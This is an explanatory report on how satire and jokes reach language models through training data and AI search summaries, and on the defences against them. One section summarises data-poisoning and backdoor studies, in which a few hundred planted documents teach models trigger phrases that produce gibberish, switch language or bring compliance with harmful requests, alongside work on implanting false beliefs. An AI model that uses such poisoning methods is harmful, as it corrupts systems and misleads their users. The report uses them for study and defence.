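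Olmo 3's developers used this kind of selection most heavily in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses better text. The midtraining mix of about 100 billion tokens took 22.5% of its text from the pool of selected web pages and another 5% from a crawl that favoured science and technology. This mix probably leaves less room for jokes late in training, but it does not reset what a model has already learned from jokes in pretraining.

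### Keeping jokes so that a model can recognise them

Removing a kind of text can also make a model worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text (insults and other abuse) had this effect and also hurt performance on most kinds of question answering. They then tried adding toxic text instead.

The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small model, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The share of 4chan text ran from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic: a prompt that asked for respectful text; steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes; and two kinds of further training, one on example answers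 and the other on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 (lower is better) on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities and other groups.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
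| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic, most clearly under steering. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan data, and the benefit shrank above that. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic examples forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is then easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were slightly better at detecting toxic text in the model trained with 25% 4chan data. However, strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

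The same reasoning seems to partly support training a model on plenty of satire. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose, and a model that has read many satirical articles should likewise get better at recognising satire. That would be useful whenever a search returns such an article.

The analogy fails for claims that the model has already absorbed. Toxicity is visible in the words a model produces, so a developer can steer the model away from it as it writes. The answer about eating rocks has no comparable signal because it is a false statement in a serious tone, and steering the model away from humour might only make it more solemn. 4chan's abuse is also easier for a model to learn to recognise than good satire, because 4chan posts are mostly abusive and sound abusive, whereas good satire often sounds like the news. The experiment therefore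 gives some support for keeping satire in training data so that models learn to recognise it, but no reason to think that reading more jokes makes a model's own factual knowledge more reliable.

Extra toxic text helped only because Li and colleagues followed it with a correction aimed at toxicity. Without that correction, the added data made things worse, as the table's first row shows. A developer who keeps satire in the training data and does nothing further gets the equivalent of that uncorrected result.

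### Attaching the source's name

A developer who keeps satire in the training data can mark it by putting the web domain at the top of each document. The crawler has already recorded the domain, so nobody has to decide which pages are jokes.

Gao and colleagues tested this on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). For the first 90% of training, each document began with its domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org". They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model that saw domains throughout training did much worse when tested without one.

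The main result was that training with domains needed less data to reach the same average score. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with domains on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. Ordinary training averaged 55.7 with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. On one of the tests, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. This is encouraging but weak evidence that training with domains reduces false beliefs, because ordinary training with the extra data reached 37.8 and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

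In a second experiment, more directly relevant to jokes, the researchers put different web domains in front of questions from a common-sense test, without worked examples. The model got 60.9% right with a trivia site's address, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with 4chan's. It had evidently learned to associate different sources with different kinds of answer. A model trained this way on The Onion might associate the jokes with that site's address and be less likely to produce them elsewhere, although the experiment did not test this.

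The label does not have to be meaningful. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping documents by source. The groups have to be fairly specific, since endings such as "org" helped less. Labelling only the most common domains also reduced the gain, so small sites matter. Descriptions written by another model, such as "gaming forum", worked about as well as domains. A developer could in principle have a model label satirical pages "news satire", but generating such descriptions took about as much computing as pretraining the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

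Another approach is to label the training texts. Li and colleagues compared their own method with an older one that begins each training text with a sentence labeling it toxic or non-toxic, and later prompts the model with the non-toxic sentence. The older method lowered the score on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 19.0, but on a second set of prompts it lowered the score only from 31.2 to 30.1. Labeling texts as satire might work just as unevenly, and someone would first have to identify which texts are satire.

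Labels also make models perform worse in some settings. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes experiments with artificial text generated by formal grammars, so the researchers knew exactly what hidden structure a model should pick up. Given a short prompt, models trained with source information were worse at inferring that structure than models trained without it. With longer prompts, the difference disappeared. People often ask AI systems short questions, so this could matter in practice, though results from artificial grammars may not carry over to real questions.

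### Does a model learn which sources to discount?

Labels would be most useful if a model detected, without being told, that some sources are usually wrong and learned less from them. Experiments show this can happen, but the effect is small and may depend on artificially tidy data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They trained models on invented biographies giving each person's birth date, university, employer and so on. One eighth of the text was useful, meaning that each fact in it appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people so that the same person rarely appeared twice. The junk reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor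 of two. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, adding the token eliminated the reduction.

The models learned from the data alone that text beginning with the token was worth remembering, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as "wikipedia.org" could play the same role. But the junk was not false and did not contradict the useful biographies, so the experiment shows that a model can prioritize a good source, not that it can reject false claims from a bad one. In a further test, the junk described only 1,000 people, whose details were repeated many times, and it did not harm the learning of useful facts. This offers little reassurance about jokes, because models learn repeated claims well.

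*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the question of disbelief. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then gave an existing model, Pythia-2.8B, further training on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living, and on definitions stating whom an alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as the names of two sources. Definitions from one source always agreed with the questions and answers, while definitions from the other never did.

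The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases from both sources, without any questions and answers. Nothing in this second stage indicated which source to believe. The model still answered questions about the new aliases better when the definitions had come from the previously reliable source. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

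Some of the follow-up tests are less reassuring. When the reliable source was right only half the time, its name made no difference, as one would hope, but when it was right 95% of the time, the model learned its false definitions better than the other source's true ones. So in training too, a joke could gain credibility once a respectable site had copied it. In one test, the model learned more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. If real models behave like this, they would not discount a satirical site with only a few pages in the training data.

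The experiment suggests that source names should work better for The Onion than for Reddit. Almost everything in The Onion is false if read literally, so its name is a nearly perfect signal. Reddit's name is a weak signal because the site has both jokes and excellent advice. The subreddit's name, which is part of a Reddit page's full address, would be more informative. Gao and colleagues found that full addresses worked as well as domains in general (56.8 against 56.7), so a developer could use them without an obvious loss.

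These experiments used toy data, and results from a more realistic setting are discouraging. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the apparent authority of their machine-written documents mattered. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited believable but fictional ones, and a third cited nobody. The model accepted the false claims equally readily from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

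The two findings are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues began each statement with a fixed string that perfectly predicted whether the statement was true. An institution's name somewhere in an ordinary web article is a much weaker signal, and a model may never have learned to use it. None of the three versions looked like satire, either, so the model had no particular reason to discount them. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who hopes a large model will discount jokes in its training data without help, because Llama 3.3 70B, the model tested, had already been trained on a large part of the web and showed little sign of having learned to do so.

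Other features of the documents had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues began with a set of poor documents that contained contradictions, vague statements and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent with one another, or more direct in stating the claim, greatly increased the model's acceptance of it. Making them more realistic did little. An article that plainly states something absurd has both of the features that mattered, because it is direct and its copies are consistent with one another.

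### How many false documents does it take?

Slocum and colleagues needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or between one and five million tokens, to implant a false claim. Data poisoning means placing text where AI systems will collect it in order to change what they say. Two studies of it are often cited as showing that much less text is enough, but neither measured the effect of a stray joke.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors.

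Even 0.001% of a large training collection is a lot of text. In a collection of 260 billion tokens, it would be 2.6 million tokens, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues found. The attack was also concentrated on chosen medical subjects. According to the study's supplement, the names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, so a very small share of the whole collection can be a large share of what it contains about one drug. And the false text replaced other text, whereas a joke on the web is added to the serious pages already there. The study shows what can result from a coordinated body of misinformation, which is very different from a single sarcastic comment.

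Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more documents when the model and its training data are larger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the normal ones to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

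In this experiment, the number of bad documents determined whether the attack succeeded, and their share of the data hardly mattered. This undermines the assumption that adding enough good text will make a fixed number of bad documents harmless. The same pattern held for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German and for one that made it comply with harmful requests.

But the figure of 250 documents does not apply to jokes. The trigger phrase appeared only in the bad documents, so nothing in the clean text taught the model to respond to it differently. With a joke about pizza, the training data also contains many ordinary pizza recipes that counteract it. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that a single pass through Common Crawl exposes a model to the capital of the United States a million times, so 250 pages naming another city would presumably have very little effect. The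 model also only had to produce gibberish when it saw the trigger, while a model that accepts a claim has to give answers consistent with it to many differently worded questions.

Jokes that fill a data void are a partial exception. If almost nobody has written seriously about how many rocks to eat, little in the training data directly contradicts the joke, and the question starts to resemble a trigger phrase. General knowledge about rocks and food still contradicts the joke indirectly. A plausible joke about an obscure subject, such as a small town's roundabouts, faces neither kind of contradiction. It may therefore need far fewer copies than a joke about something well known, although none of these studies measured how many.

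There is some evidence that good text later in training helps. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching trigger gradually became less effective. The rate varied between runs, and they could not establish why. They did not test whether such triggers still work after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A claim's plausibility affects both how fast a model learns it and how firmly the model holds it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about a false law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The researchers call such beliefs brittle. More plausible claims, such as an invented detail about Roman concrete, usually survived that kind of questioning and even a debate with another model. Believable jokes in training data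 are therefore probably more dangerous than absurd ones.

Repetition can partly make up for a lack of variety. With the amount of training held constant, 2,000 different documents shown many times were about as effective as 40,000 shown once at getting a model to accept a plausible claim. For one egregious claim, acceptance fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000. In another comparison, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. Paraphrases of a single text made the model give the false answer to a direct question, but only varied documents made it reliably apply the claim in other tasks, such as writing a recipe page. A joke that many sites have copied word for word is therefore most likely to surface when someone asks about it directly.

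For someone cleaning a dataset, how often a joke is repeated is therefore a better guide to whether to remove it than how absurd it is. Searching the data for the joke's invented details will show how many pages carry it. If only a handful do, removing them is unlikely to change the model. If thousands do, the developer should remove most of them rather than rely on warning notices, which did little against plausible claims in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

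Developers can remove most of the copies without judging whether they are funny, because they already routinely run programs that find duplicate texts and keep one of each. Which copy to keep deserves care, because a program that keeps the first one it finds may discard The Onion's page and keep the one on the geological software company's site.

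## Choose what a search system retrieves and when it answers

Even a model trained only on clean data can repeat a joke that appears in its search results. The operator of a search system therefore needs separate safeguards, which can go in several places.

### The stages of an AI search summary

An AI search summary goes through roughly five stages.

| Stage | How a joke gets through | What can stop it |
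|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to answer | The question looks ordinary, or nothing flags it as odd | A rule against answering when the search finds little reliable text |
| Rank pages | The joke matches the question better than any serious page | Lists of satirical sites, labels in a page's code, limits on forums |
| Cut out passages | The publisher's name and any label stay behind | Attaching both to every passage |
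| Write the answer | The model restates the joke as plain advice | A second source, or a check of the draft for dangerous advice |
| Show links | Few readers open them | Naming the source in the answer itself |

A search system can decide whether to answer before it retrieves anything or as the last step. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes company guidance that Overviews appear where Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", which a system can judge only after seeing what the search found. A late check is often better for jokes, because a question like "cheese not sticking to pizza" is harmless and the problem is visible only when the draft answer includes glue.

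Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from a US location in March and April 2026 and recorded each Overview, its links and the ordinary results on the same page. On average, 29.8% of the domains that an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results, so someone tracing a joke can't rely on that page to find the source. Only 3.4% of the links to the domains absent from the first page led to user-generated content (text or video posted by members of the public), compared with 18.5% of the links to domains that were also on it.

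Links come too late to protect most readers. The median Overview had eight links, so readers can easily overlook one satirical source among them. Xu and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so fewer people reach the page where the cues are. DuckDuckGo links its AI answers to only one or two sources and lets users choose how often the answers appear, from "often" to "never". With so few links, a reader is more likely to notice The Onion's name, but an answer drawn from a single page has no other source to contradict it.

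### Google's repairs of May 2024

Google's May 2024 post said the company had made "more than a dozen technical improvements" and described some of them. The table compares each of those described with a later case.

| Repair | Later case |
|---|---|
| Better detection of nonsensical queries that should get no Overview | In June 2024, a question about how much glue to add to pizza still got one |
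| Less satire and humour in Overviews | In June 2025, Google repeated The Beaverton's time zone for Cape Breton |
| Limits on user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice | The glue advice of June 2024 cited news articles, which this limit does not cover |
| Fewer Overviews for queries where they had not proved as helpful | In April 2025, a search about Cwmbran's roundabouts still got one |
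| Further limits on when health questions get an Overview | The OECD's 2026 entry describes bad advice on cancer and liver disease, though from no known joke |

These cases don't prove that the repairs failed. Google promised only to limit satire and user-generated content, and even a good filter may let through a few errors among billions of searches a day. But its post gives no target or error rate for satire, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the repairs worked. The Cape Breton answer is the hardest to excuse, because The Beaverton is well known enough that even a short list of satirical sites would have included it.

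The figures from 2026 are consistent with the claim that Google limits user-generated content. Such content made up 14.2% of the links in Overviews and 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. However, Xu and colleagues have no comparable figures from before the repairs, so the difference may already have existed then.

Google showed Overviews for 26.6% of health queries, about twice the overall rate of 13.7%, but for only 7.5% of politics queries. The health answers were relatively well sourced. Only 10.7% of their links led to user-generated content, and the cited pages supported 94.8% of their claims, the highest share of any subject, though that result comes from only 74 Overviews.

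### Refusing to answer

When the only page on a question is a joke, the safest response is to write no summary. The system can show ordinary links or tell the user that it found no reliable page. It might withhold the summary whenever few pages match the question well and all of them are satire, forum posts or copies of one text. Users would have lost almost nothing if it had done this for the question about rocks.

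A strict rule does more harm when a question is sincere but rare. Someone with an unusual error code on a 20-year-old boiler may find only one relevant page, written by the only other person who has fixed the fault and described it. The rule treats that page the same way as the rock joke. The operator could match the rule to the harm a wrong answer could do, and be strict about anything a person might swallow, inject or plug in.

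Refusing to answer also works worst for famous jokes, because once the press has covered a joke, a rule that counts pages no longer detects a data void. The system then has to detect that the question is mistaken. If someone asks how much glue to put on pizza, answering "none" is better than refusing to answer.

Google's system tends to answer the kind of question that has led it to repeat jokes as advice. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 64.7% of queries phrased as questions got an Overview, against 9.5% of other queries. The rate was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how" and 58.1% for queries of six words or more, and "How many rocks should I eat" fits both descriptions. But the study used trending queries, which are popular by definition, so its figures can't show how often Google now declines to answer in a data void.

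### Lists of satirical sites, and labels

The simplest way to control sources is to block a list of satirical sites. Platformer suggested in 2024 that Google "could probably get a long way" by dropping The Onion from its news sources.

A blocklist of satirical domains would have stopped at most three of nine well-documented jokes that AI systems repeated by accident: the CIA's highlighters, the Mount Rainier story and the Cape Breton time zone. The other six came from copies on other sites, forum comments, a serious broadcaster and a vandalised encyclopedia. These nine are only the cases that reporters noticed.

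Excluding only the original can make things worse, because the best remaining match for the question about rocks is then the copy on the geological software company's site, which looks more respectable. An operator should therefore list texts as well as sites. A program can store a fingerprint of every article on the listed sites and drop any page that reproduces a long stretch of one. This would catch a word-for-word copy without excluding a news report that quotes a sentence. It would miss a site that retells the joke in its own words, and a site that takes an invented record seriously may well do that.

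Nobody could vet all the other sites by hand. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected over 40 days cited nearly 7,500 different web hosts, more than half of them only once. Existing credibility ratings help a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rated sources in Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the whole first page, though the top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the Overviews. But the ratings covered only 60% of the links in Overviews. Most of the unrated links led to social platforms and companies' own sites, and the rock advice came from a page on a company's own site.

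Publishers can also label their satire. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites put in their code to tell search engines what a page contains, has a type called SatiricalArticle. When this label is present, an operator can trust it, because a serious publisher has no reason to call its own reporting satire. A missing label doesn't show that a page is serious, since pranksters don't want to add one and people writing forum comments have no way to. Copying an article or extracting its text also removes the label, because it is in the page's code. Reading the label before extracting the text takes an operator little effort, but it only identifies satire that the publisher chose to label.

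Both controls work better when they label satire than when they block it. Someone may want to know what The Onion wrote about geologists, or whether a strange story is satire, and a system that has removed every satirical page can't answer either question.

### Asking for a second source

Another possible rule is to repeat a claim only if two independent sources make it. Google had a similar rule in 2024, which required top web results to support an Overview, but the rock advice still appeared.

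It is hard to tell whether sources are independent. The Onion and the geological software company had the same text on two domains, and each page in the chain reporting that Bard had closed looked like further evidence for the one before. Counting domains therefore doesn't establish independence, and matching text catches only the copies that kept the wording.

AI-written pages make it even harder to count separate sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, classed about 16% of the sources these systems cited on politics, health and the environment as AI-generated. The audit did not look for jokes, and some of these pages were on government sites and may be accurate. But a model can reword one page many times, and a program that compares wording will count the results as separate sources.

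A better test is whether the second page has its own evidence. For the roundabout record, an entry from Guinness World Records would count, but not another website mentioning the record. For advice about eating something, the second page might come from a health authority. This test takes more work than counting pages, and most questions don't justify it. It would also block many true statements, because a shop's opening hours or a village council's decision may appear on only one page. The test makes most sense for claims that are surprising or could hurt someone who acted on them.

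### How much AI search uses forums, and what excluding them costs

The glue advice came from a forum, so an operator might consider excluding forums from retrieval. The effect would depend on how often the system uses them, and published counts vary widely.

Several citation counts come from marketing firms, whose clients want to appear in AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (2025) reported Profound's count of 30 million citations. Tinuiti's *AI Citation Trends Report* looked at commercial questions, and Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) gave figures from the company Promptwatch. The table also includes the academic count by Xu and colleagues.

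| Count | Period | System | Reddit's share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Engine Roundtable | August 2024 to June 2025 | Perplexity | 46.7% |
| Search Engine Roundtable | August 2024 to June 2025 | AI Overviews | 21% |
| Tinuiti | January 2026 | ChatGPT | above 5% |
| Tinuiti | January 2026 | Gemini | 0.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April 2026 | AI Overviews | 0.87% |
| Axios | 18 July to 7 August 2026 | ChatGPT | 3.83% |
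| Axios | Mid-August 2026 | ChatGPT | 0.52% |

The two figures for AI Overviews differ by a factor of 24. Google may have changed its system, but the choice of questions also affects the result. Half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sports, a topic with plenty of news reports for a search to retrieve. The figures also depend on whether a study counts queries or links. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports 7% for Reddit in AI Overviews and 42% in ordinary Google results. These seem to be shares of queries, not links, because the figures for Reddit, Facebook and Quora in ordinary results add up to more than 100%.

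Even the sudden drop in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit is uncertain. Promptwatch thought the obvious explanation was a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but warned that a fault in its own data collection could also be responsible. It found that Reddit's citations in AI Overviews fell by only 11% over the same period. Operators who want to know how exposed their systems are to forum jokes should count the forum citations in their own logs.

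The 2026 counts suggest that the largest systems now cite Reddit fairly little. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that only 18 of 4,932 citations by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, or 0.4%, were to Reddit. Both cited government and medical sites much more often. This makes a repeat of the glue answer less likely, but answers also draw less on forums, which hold first-hand accounts that no institution publishes, such as what recovery from an operation felt like or which cheap part fixed a discontinued dishwasher. Google's post called forums "a great source of authentic, first-hand information".

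Excluding Reddit alone would also achieve less than expected, because Reddit supplied only about 6% of the links to user-generated content in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied. Nearly all the rest led to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, where people also joke. User-generated content made up the largest share of links for beauty and cars, at nearly 30%, and people researching those subjects want to hear from someone who has tried the product.

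Google's stated approach of limiting such content only where it could mislead seems better than a ban, but those cases are hard to identify. A system that classifies questions by subject will put the pizza question under cooking and won't flag it as dangerous. A rule that checks the draft answer could require a source other than a forum before the system tells anyone to eat, take or mix something, and still allow the same forum as a source of opinions about pizza ovens.

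The wording of the answer also matters. According to *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, AI search consistently weakens first-person testimony, and Reddit Answers does so most, even though it draws on people's accounts of their own experience. "This worked for me" signals that a claim rests on one stranger's experience. If the answer drops that phrase, an honest anecdote and a joke both read as general advice.

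### Correcting an answer after release

When a joke gets through, the quickest fix is to block the summary for that query. This is also the narrowest fix, because it doesn't help when someone phrases the question differently. Excluding the page from retrieval helps with every phrasing, until the search finds a copy. Google said in 2024 that it went beyond fixing queries one by one and worked on updates that would cover broad sets of queries, including new ones. It also had a process for removing individual answers that broke its policies. An operator needs both broad updates and individual removals, because changing the ranking system takes too long when an answer is dangerous.

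A German lawsuit shows how slowly a complaint can move. In January 2026, people at a Munich publishing house searched for its shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overviews answered yes and described subscription traps. They had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source they cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The error did not come from a joke, but someone trying to correct one that did would face the same procedure.

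According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

The Overviews later changed, and one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. Google argued that this closed the matter. The court disagreed, because the system writes a new text for each search and the old claims could come back. A joke that has vanished from an answer could return for the same reason, so the operator should find out why the answer changed and try other wordings of the question.

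A joke's author can do less. Adding a label to the original page helps only if the search reads the page again, the system passes the label on, and the answer draws on that page instead of a copy. A label on the copy may help more. For instance, the software company's later note about the rocks is on the page that Google had used. In spring 2026, publishers could also keep their pages out of Overviews with two general instructions to search engines, "noindex" and "nosnippet". But these also affected ordinary search results, so a satirical paper would have become less visible to readers who understood the joke. Copies elsewhere would have remained available.

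### Who is liable

In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the Munich court held Google directly liable for the Overviews. German courts had long required search engines to act only after notice of an obvious violation, because people could not use the web without them. The court found that this reasoning did not apply to Overviews, which people can do without. An Overview also summarises and evaluates pages in new wording, and this one contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court therefore treated it as Google's own statement. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

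Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Much of this is hard to apply to a joke. Google has since told The Decoder (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026) that it designs Overviews to "reflect" information already on the web. That description fits the Munich case poorly, because the link to the other companies was invented, but it fits the rock advice fairly well. The judgment partly covers repeated claims too. Some of the accusations may have come from customer reviews, and the court held that Google had made them its own by putting them into a new text. It also held that reviews by unknown users did not show the claims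 to be true.

Satire about a real person or company is probably the greatest legal risk. The court judged a statement by what a reasonable reader would understand from its words and the visible context. Readers of a satirical site can recognise an invented scandal as a joke. An Overview that repeats the scandal without naming the site presents it as fact, so a sentence could be unlawful in the Overview even if it was lawful on the site.

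In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno lists related decisions from other German courts, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and argues that they are converging on holding the operator liable. But four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected a claim against Google (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had complained that Google's AI answers named its brands alongside cheap imitations. The court reasoned that an attentive user sees an Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own.

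The Berlin court also found that Google does not influence which sources an answer uses, which is hard to reconcile with Google's account of how it limits satire and forum posts. But the court was mainly concerned with whether Google favoured its advertisers, and it decided the case under trademark law, where the question is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication. The two decisions can therefore both stand, even though they describe the same product very differently.

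*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google would appeal against the Munich ruling, and the Hamm case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the law is not settled. The Munich order protects a company's reputation and awards no damages. Neither court had to decide whether an operator would have to compensate someone who fell ill after following a joke.

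## Detect satire and sarcasm in a text

A list of satirical sites works only when the publisher is known. A copied article, or a comment on a forum where most people are sincere, has to be judged by its text, which satire and sarcasm detectors try to do. Inexpensive language models now classify clear examples almost perfectly, but detectors still make many mistakes on real posts. Where jokes are rare, most of the posts that even a good detector flags are sincere.

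The oldest detectors rely on cues that researchers chose by hand, such as punctuation or slang, and a simple program learns how much weight to give each. A fine-tuned classifier is a small pretrained model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, trained further on labelled examples, from which it learns its own cues. A prompted language model is instructed to say whether a text is sarcastic, perhaps with a couple of examples, and draws on what it learned in pretraining, including facts about the world.

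Researchers usually report precision, the share of flagged texts that are satire or sarcasm, and recall, the share of satirical or sarcastic texts that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

### Cues chosen by hand

Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016), in *Fake News or Truth?*, collected 360 articles, half of them satirical. They paired most of the satirical articles, those from The Onion and The Beaverton, with real reports on similar subjects, and a linguist compared each pair. The last line of a satirical article was commonly a punchline, and it often mentioned a new person or place. A Beaverton story about scientists discovering that Jesus is Lord, for example, ends with researchers from "Christopher Hitchens Memorial University" drinking whisky. Quotations in the satirical articles also contained more clauses than those in the real reports.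 One in The Onion was three times as long as its counterpart in The New York Times.

The researchers turned these observations into five measures: new names in the last sentence, a last sentence unrelated to the first, the mix of parts of speech, negative words, and punctuation. A program that weighted only words and word pairs had a precision of 78% and a recall of 87%. The best combination added new names, parts of speech and punctuation, which raised precision to 90% but lowered recall to 84%. Slang and swearing were frequent in the satire but did not improve the predictions.

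These cues depend on having the whole article. A passage from the middle of the rock article, for example, would leave out the punchline about boulders. A forum comment of two or three sentences lacks that structure.

### Learning the publisher instead of the satire

Labelling thousands of articles by hand is slow, so researchers often label everything from The Onion as satire and everything from an ordinary newspaper as genuine. In *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) suspected that detectors trained this way learn to recognise publishers. For instance, "Postillon" is the third most common word in articles from Der Postillon, a German satirical site. In an earlier collection, the training and test articles came from the same real newspapers, so a program could have scored well by recognising those newspapers and labelling everything else satire.

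The three researchers trained a neural network on almost 330,000 German articles from four newspapers and 11 satirical sources. In one satirical article, the network focused on "dpo", Der Postillon's parody of the news agency dpa. The researchers then trained a version with an adversary, a second component that predicts the publisher from the network's internal representation of the article, and penalised the network when the adversary did well. This version focused on the phrase "series of murders" instead of "dpo". In a story about letting refugees' families join them only if mothers-in-law came too, it picked out the joke.

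Removing the publisher clues cost almost nothing. Precision was about 99% with or without the adversary, and recall slipped from 50.1% to 49.4%. But the test articles came from the same 15 sources as the training articles, so the experiment doesn't show that the adversary helps with unfamiliar ones. The evidence that the original network relied on publishers is also fairly thin. It consists mainly of examples like "dpo", because the network's internal representation identified the right publisher for only 55.7% of articles, and always guessing the most common newspaper would have scored 53.9%. (Satire made up just 3% of the collection, so this average reveals little about the satirical sites.)

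A more direct test is to try a detector on publishers that were not in its training data. *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) reports this test for another German detector, which reached only 88.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 76.3%.

The confusion between publisher and satire matters most for copied jokes. If an operator knows that a page comes from The Onion, a list of satirical sites is faster and more reliable than a detector. A detector is useful for pages like the software company's copy of the rock article. Some clues survive a word-for-word copy, as "dpo" would in a dateline, but the site's own name and standard phrases often don't. A detector will therefore do worse on copies than its score on familiar publishers suggests. Before relying on one, an operator could remove the publishers' names from some satirical articles, add a satirical site's name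 to some real ones, and see whether the verdicts change.

### Reddit's "/s" marks as labels

The best-known source of sarcasm labels is the writers themselves. Reddit users often end a sarcastic comment with "/s". *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) uses this mark as the label in SARC, a collection of 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017. About 1.3 million of them, or 0.25%, have the mark. These labels are valuable because they come from the only person who knows for certain what the comment meant.

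The labels are noisy because many Reddit users don't mark their sarcasm with "/s". Khodak and colleagues kept only comments by people who had already used the mark, and dropped replies to sarcastic comments, where people tend to continue the joke without marking it. They checked 500 marked and 500 unmarked comments by hand and found that 1% of the marked ones were not sarcastic and 2% of the unmarked ones clearly were.

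Unmarked comments outnumber marked ones by about 400 to 1, so even a 2% error rate produces many mislabelled comments. If the sample was representative, SARC contains more than ten million sarcastic comments labelled as sincere, or roughly eight for each one labelled correctly. This estimate is rough because it is based on about ten comments. Many experiments reduce the problem by using equal numbers of marked and unmarked comments, so that mislabelled ones make up only a small part of the data.

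Some people add "/s" only when readers might otherwise miss the joke, so the marked comments are not a random sample of sarcasm either. In a simple classifier trained on SARC, "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" were among the strongest signs of sarcasm, while ":)" and "lol" counted against it. Nathan Poe had recommended using a smiley to signal parody. Perhaps people who add one feel no need for "/s" as well, in which case SARC would label their jokes as sincere.

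Many comments are also impossible to judge on their own. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, takes one of its tasks from SARC and notes that many of the examples make sense only with the image or article being discussed. To find comments that could stand alone, it kept only the 679 of 64,666 that had at least 100 characters and a reply.
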